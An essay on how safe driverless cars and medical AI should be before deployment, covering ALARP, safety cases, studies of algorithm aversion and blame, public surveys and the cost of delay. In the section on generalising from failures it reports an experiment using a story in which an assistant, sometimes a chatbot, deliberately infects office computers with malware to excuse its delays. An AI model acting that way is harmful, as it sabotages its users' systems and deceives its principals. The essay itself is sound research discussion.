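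Under ALARP, a company may have to install a safer version even if the old one is within the limit. Suppose a fleet of taxis causes 0.3 deaths a year, and a new version would prevent a tenth of them. At the 2008 British value of about £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is about £50,000 a year. Installing the update costs almost nothing, but testing it costs £200,000, and the company expects to replace it after a year. The cost is four times the benefit, so the company may leave the update out if the disproportion factor is 2 but must install it if the factor is 10. The calculation assumes that the new version is safer, so ALARP can't be a reason to skip the tests.

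It is less clear what the duty would require for privately owned cars, because the computers in older ones may not be able to run the new version. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that, under the EU's rules, managing safety over a vehicle's lifetime may mean offering owners replacement equipment as well as software updates.

A safety case shows which evidence an update affects. Suppose the driverless hospital shuttle's safety case relies on a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and retraining increases that to 0.5 seconds. The shuttle then needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h instead of 7.5. That is still less than the 13 metres a careful driver needs, so the claim that the shuttle stops as well as a careful driver still holds. The company has to repeat the tests with a dummy pedestrian, but its brake inspection records are still valid. If one model makes every driving decision, the company has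 to re-examine much more of the case.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a traditional safety case largely stands until the next design change or certification. They add that when a product is built on another company's AI model, the supplier may change the model in ways the product's owner can't control. A hospital could then be relying on a safety case for the previous model. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep numbered versions of the safety case, update it with test and monitoring results, and store approved versions where oversight bodies can trace the changes. A hospital could also require a contract that lets it keep using the tested model until it has assessed the new one.

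### Tightening the limit over time

A regulator can also decide in advance to tighten a limit as a fleet grows. There is good reason to do so, because the same death rate causes more deaths in a larger fleet. At one death per ten million hours, 1,000 taxis each operating 3,000 hours a year would cause 0.3 deaths a year, and 100,000 would cause 30. The larger fleet also gathers evidence faster. If the regulator halves the limit, the company needs twice as many hours without a death to show that it complies, but 100,000 taxis would cover the necessary 60 million hours in about ten weeks.

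A stricter limit could backfire if it applied only to new versions. A company whose latest software was safer than its old software but did not meet the new limit would then have a reason to keep the old software on the road. The regulator could avoid this by setting a date from which the limit applies to every car in service, and by allowing any update that improves safety until then.

Ciuffo and colleagues advise manufacturers to tighten their criteria over time, but they don't suggest how fast or by how much. This advice directly follows a remark that society is more reluctant to accept crashes involving automated vehicles than crashes involving conventional ones. They don't base the advice on better technology or larger fleets.

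## Do people judge machine errors more harshly than human errors?

Experiments give only mixed support to the idea that people are less willing to accept mistakes by machines than mistakes by humans, partly because researchers measure different reactions. If a driverless taxi scrapes a woman's parked car, they could measure how serious she thinks the damage is, whether she blames the taxi, the company that built it or nobody, and whether she becomes warier of that company's taxis or of other companies' taxis as well. These reactions don't have to go together. For example, she may stop using the company's taxis without blaming anyone for the damage.

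### Giving up on a machine that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a paper on why people reject statistical forecasts that are better than human ones. Researchers now also use the term for judging an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same mistake.

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used real applications to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first made 15 predictions and learned how accurate they were, others saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles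 of the true result.

The model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentiles and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had watched the model were much less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Watching their own larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions.

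Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in an online study in which 1,446 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, although the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

In most of these studies the human forecaster was the participant, so pride could explain part of the result. The last study ruled out that explanation by having 354 people choose between the model and a stranger. Those who had seen the model's errors were again less likely to choose it. But seeing the stranger's errors also reduced confidence in the stranger, from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, so people do take human mistakes into account.

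People seem to become averse to the machine only after they have seen it err. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) had 452 people make forecasts with help from an imperfect adviser, either a human or an algorithm. People who knew nothing of the adviser's record relied on the human and the algorithm equally, but those who had seen the record relied less on the algorithm.

This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or a human who performed equally well. In the 25 studies where people reported their trust, they trusted machines less by 0.11 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the 18 that measured trust through behaviour,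 such as relying on the partner when the outcome was uncertain, the difference was 0.02. Most people who deal with a machine haven't just watched it fail, and the analysis wasn't limited to those who had.

### Identical mistakes

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had 1,199 Americans read one of two stories online. In one, a college tests either an admissions officer or a computer program on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who failed to graduate. The officer or program misses 16 of the 30. In the other, a company tests either a human analyst or a program on 100 loudspeakers, 30 of them faulty. The analyst or program misses 12 of the 30.

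The researchers also varied which method was usual. They told some participants that humans had done the job for the past ten years, that 85% of the industry used humans and that the system depended on them. They told the others the same about algorithms. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how much the continued use of the method worried them, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score from 1 to 6. Participants also said whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future.

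| Story | Usual method | Score for human's error | Score for algorithm's error | Chose human after human's error | Chose algorithm after algorithm's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

People rated the algorithm's error as worse in every row, but the gap was less than half as large when algorithms, rather than humans, usually did the job. Their choice of who should do the job after an error changed even more. When humans usually did it, about half the participants would keep using a human who had erred, but few would keep using an algorithm that had. When algorithms usually did it, that preference disappeared in the admissions story and reversed in the loudspeaker story.

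Some of what looks like a dislike of machines may therefore be a dislike of anything new. If so, people should become more tolerant of driverless cars' mistakes as the cars become common. But the experiment doesn't show that familiarity alone would have this effect, because the participants also read that the system depended on the usual method, which is a practical reason to keep that method.

Judging the algorithm more harshly could also be partly reasonable, because the same mistake may have wider consequences when a program makes it. The admissions officer in the story was one person, and a college could train or replace that person without changing how anyone else worked. A program that misses half the failing students may do so at every college that has bought it.

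People can also be more upset by a human's mistake than by a machine's. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) compared 250 people's reactions to errors by a human or an AI. Human errors caused stronger negative emotions, whether the errors were minor or serious. Anger is a poor guide to what people will do next, though, because a customer who is angry at a clerk may later forgive them, and one who stays calm about a machine's error may stop using it.

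### Who gets the blame

People tend to hold machines less responsible than humans. Across 12 studies that Zhou and colleagues found, the average difference was about half a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person judging the machine gave it less responsibility than about 70% of people gave the human. The measure includes credit for good results as well as blame for bad ones, so it isn't specific to errors.

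Companies can benefit from this leniency. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, showed 251 people a news item about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles with a cruise control problem. They told half the participants that an algorithm had caused the defect and the other half that employees had. The algorithm group had a better opinion of the company (4.59 versus 4.17 on a seven-point scale) and held the algorithm less responsible than the other group held the employees.

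In another of their experiments, 157 people read about an electronics company that had apologised for an offensive slogan in a charity campaign. Participants could donate up to $1.50 of their own pay through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

The leniency disappeared when the researchers gave a faulty investment program the name Charles. Opinions of the company fell from 4.25 to 3.74, close to the 3.63 it received when a human manager had made the mistake. Srinivasan and Abi attribute both results to how much of a mind people see in the program. People are slower to blame something they think can't intend or plan, and a human name makes a program seem more capable of both.

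Many automated cars still have a human supervisor, so people may have to divide the blame for a crash between the two. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had erred, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had erred, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would therefore react too weakly to faulty software.

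Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an office setting. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with a loan, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The story didn't say which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. They saw the AI as less free to act differently, which seems to explain much of the difference.

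However, people don't always favour the machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three experiments with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and this effect was no stronger or weaker for machines than for humans. In the third experiment, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

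In some experiments, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes one by Hong, in which 248 people read about car accidents and consistently blamed the self-driving car more, especially if the victim died. The paper also cites other studies with similar results, but in a study of 513 people by Stuart and Kneer, which it cites too, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision.

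These findings on blame are hard to reconcile fully, perhaps because participants interpret "the self-driving car" differently. Some may be thinking of the machine and others of the company that made it, whose engineers could have done better. Researchers could test this by letting participants divide the blame among the software, the manufacturer, the owner and any supervisor. The results would also be more useful to regulators, who can fine a manufacturer but not a program.

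### Holding one failure against other machines

The evidence is more consistent that people think less of other machines after one fails. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. According to Manoli and colleagues' summary, an AI's failure lowered people's opinions of other AIs with similar jobs more than a human's failure lowered their opinions of other humans.

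In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that people generalised more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, in four experiments each set in a different context. This seemed to be partly because people thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes.

Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of mistakes. In their story, an assistant infects office computers with malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers get into trouble for the delays. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. Participants thought worse of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about equally strong for chatbots and humans.

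In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants were asked about AIs or humans in general. They now thought worse of AIs after one AI's misconduct, but one human's misconduct didn't change their view of humanity. Yet they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. The comparison between the two groups is somewhat uneven, because participants are human themselves and have met thousands of other people.

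People are sometimes right to generalise from one machine to another, since cars with the same software share its faults. If one driverless taxi misses a stop sign hidden by a branch, a passenger has good reason to avoid the whole fleet until the company corrects the fault.

The inference is weaker for a competitor's taxis, which may have different sensors and training data, though their software could still share the blind spot. It makes no sense for a program that reads X-rays, so people who distrust all three equally are taking a sound inference too far.

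If passengers blame every company for one company's crash, a careless company bears only part of the damage from its mistakes, and a careful company bears some of it too. The careful company then has a reason to want strict rules for its competitors.

### Why people can blame a machine less and reject it sooner

Someone who thinks of a program as a mindless thing that can't learn may blame it less for a mistake, because blame depends on whether it could and should have acted differently. But they may also be more reluctant to keep using it, because they expect it to make the same mistake again.

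If a radiologist and a hospital's program both miss the same tumour, a patient might be furious with the radiologist, who could have looked more carefully, and feel no anger at the program. The patient might still choose the radiologist next time, believing that a doctor who has missed one tumour will look harder for the next. This patient would appear to favour the machine in a survey about blame but appear averse to it in a survey about future use.

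The result also depends on the details of the scenario. People may see a machine as the only possible culprit when it acts alone, but if a human supervises it, they can blame the supervisor, who is a more familiar target. Participants will also judge a program more harshly if it is described as new and unusual than if it is one that everybody already uses. Zhou and colleagues found that results on responsibility varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so a regulator cannot use a single average to predict how people will react to a particular crash.

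### From stories to real crashes

In most of these experiments, people read a few paragraphs about an invented error and answer questions for a small payment. This format makes it easy to change one detail at a time, but nobody is hurt, and participants may give the answer they think a fair person should give.

The study format seems to affect the results. Zhou and colleagues found that in nine online studies using imaginary situations, participants held machines less responsible than humans by 0.63 standard deviations. In the three studies that put people in a laboratory with a partner, the difference was 0.19 and could have been due to chance. The laboratory results are a reason to doubt the size of the online difference, but three studies are too few to show that it disappears in real life.

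Many of the participants were Americans recruited through websites that pay people to take surveys. They may be more comfortable with computers than the general public, and attitudes could differ in countries with other experiences of technology. Most of the stories also concern offices, banks or websites, and people's reactions to a wrong loan decision may not predict how parents would react if a driverless car hit a child outside a school.

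A single error also doesn't show how often errors happen, which is the most important fact for judging safety. A person who reads that a driverless car has injured a cyclist learns nothing about how many cyclists human drivers would have injured over the same distance. Dietvorst and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people a series of results for the model and the human, and many still chose the worse forecaster. But the participants had at most $10 at stake, and people might weigh the two records more carefully if they were choosing between a driverless car and a human driver for their own trip.

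Srinivasan and Abi came closer to a real event by using an actual recall, although they made up its cause. Real crashes are harder to interpret because so much happens at once. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The outcome resembles the pattern in Awad and colleagues' hypothetical cases, but prosecutors have to follow criminal law, so their decision doesn't show whom the public blamed.

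After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It would be hard to tell from an opinion poll taken afterwards whether people who lost trust in Cruise were reacting to the crash, to the company's conduct or to both.

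Ride records would be better evidence because they directly measure what people do when they have a real choice. Researchers could compare how many trips people took with a driverless taxi company before and after a widely reported crash, and do the same for a ride-hailing company after a similar crash by one of its human drivers. They could also check whether trips with other driverless companies fell, to see if people generalise from one company's crash to the others. The records wouldn't show how pedestrians felt about the cars, because pedestrians can't choose whether to share the road with them.

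### Does it help if the machine learns?

If people give up on machines because they think machines repeat their mistakes, evidence of learning should make them more forgiving. Berger and colleagues tested this by showing some participants an adviser whose forecasts became more accurate over time. Participants relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, but this effect disappeared when the algorithm improved.

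In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that clearly showing people that an algorithm could learn from past mistakes increased their trust in it and made them more likely to prefer its predictions to a human's (*How to overcome algorithm aversion*, as reported by The Living Library).

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to make people use it more. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five experiments in which 1,167 people could use algorithms for financial or medical tasks and were paid in a way that rewarded good choices. They used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without it. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements also increased use more for the labelled algorithms.

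Srinivasan and Abi found that learning could have the opposite effect on a company's reputation. They told 310 people that Twitter had mistakenly shown some users offensive posts. People rated Twitter 4.76 out of 7 when the error came from an ordinary algorithm, but 4.21 when it came from a machine learning algorithm, described to them as learning from past data and analyses. Twitter received almost the same rating, 4.20, when employees were responsible, so describing the algorithm as one that learns removed the leniency people had otherwise shown.

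The two findings are compatible because "learning" can suggest different things. Participants who watched an adviser improve had evidence that its next forecast would be better, which is a good reason to keep using it. The people judging Twitter heard that the algorithm learned from data, but not that it had corrected anything. Srinivasan and Abi had predicted the harsher reaction, reasoning that a program that learns for itself seems more like a person, and so more responsible for what it does. Advertising driverless cars as learners could therefore bring their maker more passengers and also more criticism after a crash.

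These experiments measured trust, use and opinions of a company, mostly with low stakes, so they can't show whether a bereaved family would blame a driverless car less because its maker had since corrected the fault. The family might take the quick correction as proof that the company could have prevented the death.

Real products also improve less steadily than the adviser in an experiment. Waymo's cars in Austin passed stopped school buses at least five more times after the company changed the software to prevent it. Parents who excused the first incident because the cars would learn from it had less reason to excuse later ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how people react when a system repeats a mistake its maker said it had corrected with how they react when a human does the same.

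For now, a regulator should be careful about letting companies use "learning" as a selling point, because the label can increase use even if the next version is no safer. The regulator could require a company to show that the particular fault has become rarer in the cars on the road before it uses the label.

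## Should the limit be stricter because the public demands it?

People are more consistent when researchers ask them in advance how safe a machine should be than when they react to its mistakes. Most want it to be safer than a human. But they differ widely on how much safer, and many care at least as much about who checks it.

### How much safer people want machines to be

The best-known figure is that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, inferred it from a survey of 499 people in China. They did not ask anyone how many times as safe the cars should be. One group considered ordinary traffic, and the other considered a future in which self-driving cars provided daily transport. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people,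 as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

Half of the first group found a risk of about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers easy to accept or fully acceptable. For half of the second group to rate self-driving cars the same way, the risk had to be as low as 0.5 deaths, about a quarter as many.

Peng Liu called the result "not conclusive" because it came from a single survey, in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* Liu, Wang and Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5, compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4 respectively.

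The researchers also told 120 South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the acceptability of its risks at 4.61, almost the same as the 4.62 that another group gave a taxi with an average human driver. A self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored about half a point lower than the human-driven one. The researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might also have closed that gap.

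A regulator couldn't simply turn these answers into law, because the participants also rejected the risk of ordinary driving. China had an estimated 188 road deaths per million people a year, about 90 times what half the Chinese participants would accept from human drivers. In South Korea, the actual risk was about eight times the acceptable risk. Fischhoff and colleagues found the same kind of gap among American volunteers in 1978. Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, which makes the ratio between two such judgments uncertain too.

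Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in a paper also called *How safe is safe enough?*, put the question more directly to 1,745 Americans. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies measured how safely each human driver drove. Participants used a slider to set the lowest level of safety they would accept for a ride, from 0% (as many accidents as the average human driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver.

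The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car. Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had misread the percentages as rankings, so they used rankings in a second survey, of 896 Americans. The median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of US drivers.

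A third study, of 1,925 people recruited online, casts doubt on overconfidence as the explanation for the high demands. That explanation seems plausible because people who think they drive very well would expect to gain little from a machine that is slightly better than average. Half of the participants first read that people tend to overrate themselves. This lowered their average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't fall significantly. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

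The second and third studies can't confirm the "four to five times" figure. A car that is safer than 79% of drivers might be slightly or many times safer than the average, depending on how much risk varies among drivers.

### Patients and hospital staff

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing et al., 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital that began using a program to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays. The program misclassified the first patient. The team then asked colleagues at a morning conference how often radiologists and reporting radiographers "may" make mistakes on such X-rays, and how often AI may. The 44 people whose answers were included would accept an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

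In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such cases, and this program had an error rate of 13%. The staff's limit for AI would therefore have ruled out a program about as accurate as the people it was meant to relieve.

This was a small, informal poll of hospital staff, who may worry about their jobs as well as their patients. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have encouraged them to give a different number for AI. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would accept an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap between the averages from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

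Newer surveys of patients suggest that many want a second opinion more than they want a stricter limit. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (2025), only 23 of 518 patients were comfortable with AI reading their mammograms alone, but 71% wanted it as a second reader. If AI flagged something abnormal, 89% of those who answered would want a radiologist to look before they had further tests, while 51% would want AI to check a radiologist's abnormal finding.

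In a 2026 study, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether there was a second checker. They cared much less whether a human or AI made the decision, and hardly at all which did the checking. Some participants rejected AI entirely in their written comments, so the rankings don't represent everyone's views. But they suggest that people may care less about whether AI is involved when they have to weigh several features at once than when a survey draws attention to it.

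### What people in Britain said after discussing it

Members of the public had longer to think in six workshops that the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility helped run for the British government. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), published in June with the draft safety principles, describes the results. The 84 participants came from Leicester, Stirling and the countryside around Acle in Norfolk, and drivers and non-drivers met separately. They questioned an expert, discussed road casualties, sorted cards describing driving situations and compared kinds of safety evidence.

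Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging automated vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. The government calls this "moderate positive support". The participants weren't a representative sample, so the change is more informative than either percentage.

Many people found the phrase "careful and competent" vague, and one driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Much of the support came only once people understood that the benchmark was higher than average driving, which the facilitators showed on a graph. Even then, some thought it meant the best 5% of drivers and others thought it meant about half of them.

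The researchers recommend criteria that set the benchmark at "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's draft principles are less demanding, since a driver can be sober, attentive and law-abiding without being among the best. Some participants may therefore have endorsed a stricter standard than the government has proposed.

When participants described good driving, they talked about anticipating hazards, leaving space for cyclists and staying patient. They seldom mentioned casualty rates, and most knew little about them. Learning how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads mainly reinforced their existing opinions. Those who already thought most drivers were careful considered the number low for the amount of driving, and the rest considered it high.

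This is a reason to explain a safety standard in terms of behaviour, but it doesn't make behaviour better evidence of safety than crash records. The participants seemed to recognise this. When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world results such as collision and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information from manufacturers and thought the government should set the benchmark. One driver in Leicester expected companies to start well but then let their standards become "diluted over the years".

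The Department for Transport also cites *Safety first?*, a DG Cities survey report that found making automated vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support, although safety wasn't a priority for many respondents. The department still proposed the lower standard, partly to avoid delay.

### Social acceptance in the EU's guidance

The EU's guidance leaves this decision to manufacturers. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, a manufacturer may consider the "particular low societal acceptance" of crashes involving automated vehicles when setting its acceptance criteria. The guidance is voluntary and gives no size for the adjustment or method for measuring acceptance, so a manufacturer could tighten its limit a lot, slightly or not at all. The British participants would probably have disliked this, since they didn't want companies to set their own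 standards.

Suppose a manufacturer applied the "five times as safe" figure literally to the EU's example of one death in ten million hours. The limit would become one death in 50 million hours. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would then need 150 million hours without a death to show compliance, instead of 30 million. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would take 50 years to log those hours instead of ten. Until then, the public would have to rely largely on the word of a company that many people don't trust.

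### Reasons to follow the public

The strongest reason to follow public demand is that people should have a say in the risks that others impose on them. Layfield made this argument about nuclear power, and it also applies to a pedestrian who never chose to share the street with driverless taxis. Liu, Wang and Vincent call the level of acceptable risk a political matter, and they don't intend their own figures for immediate use in regulation.

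Shariff and colleagues asked participants what they would ride in themselves, so their surveys are weak evidence of what people would consent to as pedestrians. Someone may refuse to ride in a car and still be happy for others to ride in it. Passengers who want a stricter standard than the law's can also take another taxi, but pedestrians have no such choice, so a regulator has more reason to ask what pedestrians would accept.

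Lack of control is another reason. A driver who is nervous in fog can slow down, while a passenger in a driverless car has to trust the software. Regulators already set stricter limits for people with less choice. The HSE's upper limit for members of the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers, though a death is equally bad in either group. But a passenger in an ordinary taxi also isn't driving, and participants still demanded more of the self-driving taxi. Pedestrians don't control human drivers either. Lack of control therefore can't explain all of the extra safety people demand of machines.

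A third reason is that cars with the same software can fail together. This is a real difference in risk, but a stricter limit on average deaths may not make such failures less likely. Suppose a fleet causes 50 deaths a year in unconnected crashes and also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a faulty update that kills 1,000 people. That chance adds only one death a year to the average, so the company could meet a limit three times as strict by preventing about two-thirds of the ordinary crashes, without making its updates any safer. A regulator worried about disasters should limit that risk separately, as the HSE does for industrial accidents, and require companies to release updates to a few cars first.

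Finally, one scandal could end a technology that would have saved many lives. In October 2017, 63% of Americans told the American Automobile Association they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the share had risen to 73%. Shariff and colleagues also mention threats and physical attacks against self-driving cars after her death.

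The risk of a scandal justifies a stricter limit only if the limit would reduce that risk enough to outweigh the harm from delay. Suppose a fleet would prevent 500 deaths a year. If a stricter limit delayed it by two years, 1,000 more people would die, and if a scandal ended the service for ten years, 5,000 more would die. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes the scandal at least 20 percentage points less likely. Nobody has good evidence for such a figure. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information, so penalties for dishonesty might prevent some scandals with far less loss of life than a delay.

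### What waiting could cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths if the government allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and compared this with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they tried. The numbers were similar at best, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths. Over the first 15 years, allowing the cars early could save thousands of lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

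RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios in detail. In the first, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the government holds the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, so the cars do 80% of the driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

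These totals depend heavily on how the cars improve after release. RAND's list of assumptions that users of the model must supply includes the cars' safety over time and how far people can upgrade cars already on the road.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a country would have 40,000 road deaths a year if humans did all the driving, and that driverless cars do a quarter of the driving as soon as the regulator allows them. They would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than humans, and 9,000 if 90% safer. We assume that a single update to every car raises safety from the first level to the second.

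| Policy | When cars become 90% safer | Deaths prevented over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | Never | 30,000 |
| Wait until cars are 90% safer | After 10 years | 180,000 |
| Release now | After 8 years | 206,000 |
| Release now | After 10 years | 190,000 |
| Release now | After 12 years | 174,000 |

If early release has no effect on progress, it saves 10,000 more lives than waiting. If it speeds up progress by two years, because companies learn from more driving, it saves 26,000 more. But if it slows progress by more than 15 months, waiting is better. That could happen if a company lost interest in improving a car it was already allowed to sell, if older cars couldn't run the new software, or if a bad crash led the government to halt development.

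Kalra accepted the danger of a backlash. In RAND's article, she said the right answer was probably between cars that are "just better than average" and cars that are nearly perfect. (Her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.)

The number of lives saved in the model also depends on people using the cars. If only 11% of Americans would ride in a car that was 10% safer, as Shariff and colleagues found, early approval would save fewer lives at first. But their participants were answering about an imaginary service, and people may become more willing once they have tried a real one.

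Kalra and Groves were writing when companies had small test fleets with safety drivers. Waymo then expanded a taxi service city by city, and people couldn't buy a fully driverless car in 2020, so neither of their two scenarios matches what happened. Waymo's service has had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers on the same streets, which makes it about 5.6 times as safe by this measure. That is safer than the surveys in China and South Korea suggest people want driverless cars to be, although nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths.

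Waymo's record weakens the assumption that driverless cars must be widely used while only slightly safer than human drivers before they can become much safer. Over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of what Americans drive in a year, Waymo had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, according to figures cited by the Department for Transport. But this is one company's record, and a limit based on it could keep out a competitor whose cars were only 30% safer than human drivers. If those cars replaced average human driving on the same roads, each year of delay would still mean more deaths.

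### Differences in risk and differences in attitude

Some public demands for a stricter limit reflect real differences in risk. A careful driver who switches to a car that is only as safe as the average driver puts herself in more danger, so she is right to ask for a safer one. Comparing the car with careful and competent drivers largely meets this concern. A new system's crash rate is also less certain than the rate for human drivers. The regulator can address this uncertainty without changing the limit, by requiring more confidence that the system meets it, especially after a major update, and by starting with a small fleet.

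Other demands would remain even if everyone knew that the machine and the human were equally safe. In their taxi experiments, Liu, Wang and Vincent told students in China and South Korea that a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students still trusted it less than a human driver and felt more afraid of it. Lower trust accounted for most of their reluctance to accept the risk, and lower trust and fear both made them less willing to ride. If the students believed what they were told about the car's safety, the difference reflects their attitude toward self-driving cars. But some may have doubted that anyone could know the car was that safe, which would be reasonable given how few miles most systems have driven.

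Following public attitudes can also lead to more harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, apparently because harm from something meant to protect them felt like a betrayal. If 100,000 people made that choice, 1,000 more would go unprotected to spare ten from harm by the vaccine. Unless that harm was far worse than the disease, the group would be worse off. A regulator who banned a safer car because its rare failures were especially upsetting could make the same mistake.

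Public attitudes also change over time. Participants in the British workshops expected to demand less proof once they were used to the vehicles. A limit that followed public opinion would therefore loosen as people relaxed and tighten after a widely reported crash, even if the cars' safety had not changed.

Shariff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should resist the public's more irrational biases but understand them well enough to make policies that the people affected will accept. They also think companies should promise less about safety, since a fatal crash seems worse after a pledge to prevent 90% of deaths. Regulators can respond to distrust without keeping a safer car off the road by paying for independent tests, publishing the results for each software version and letting pedestrians as well as passengers comment on the limit.
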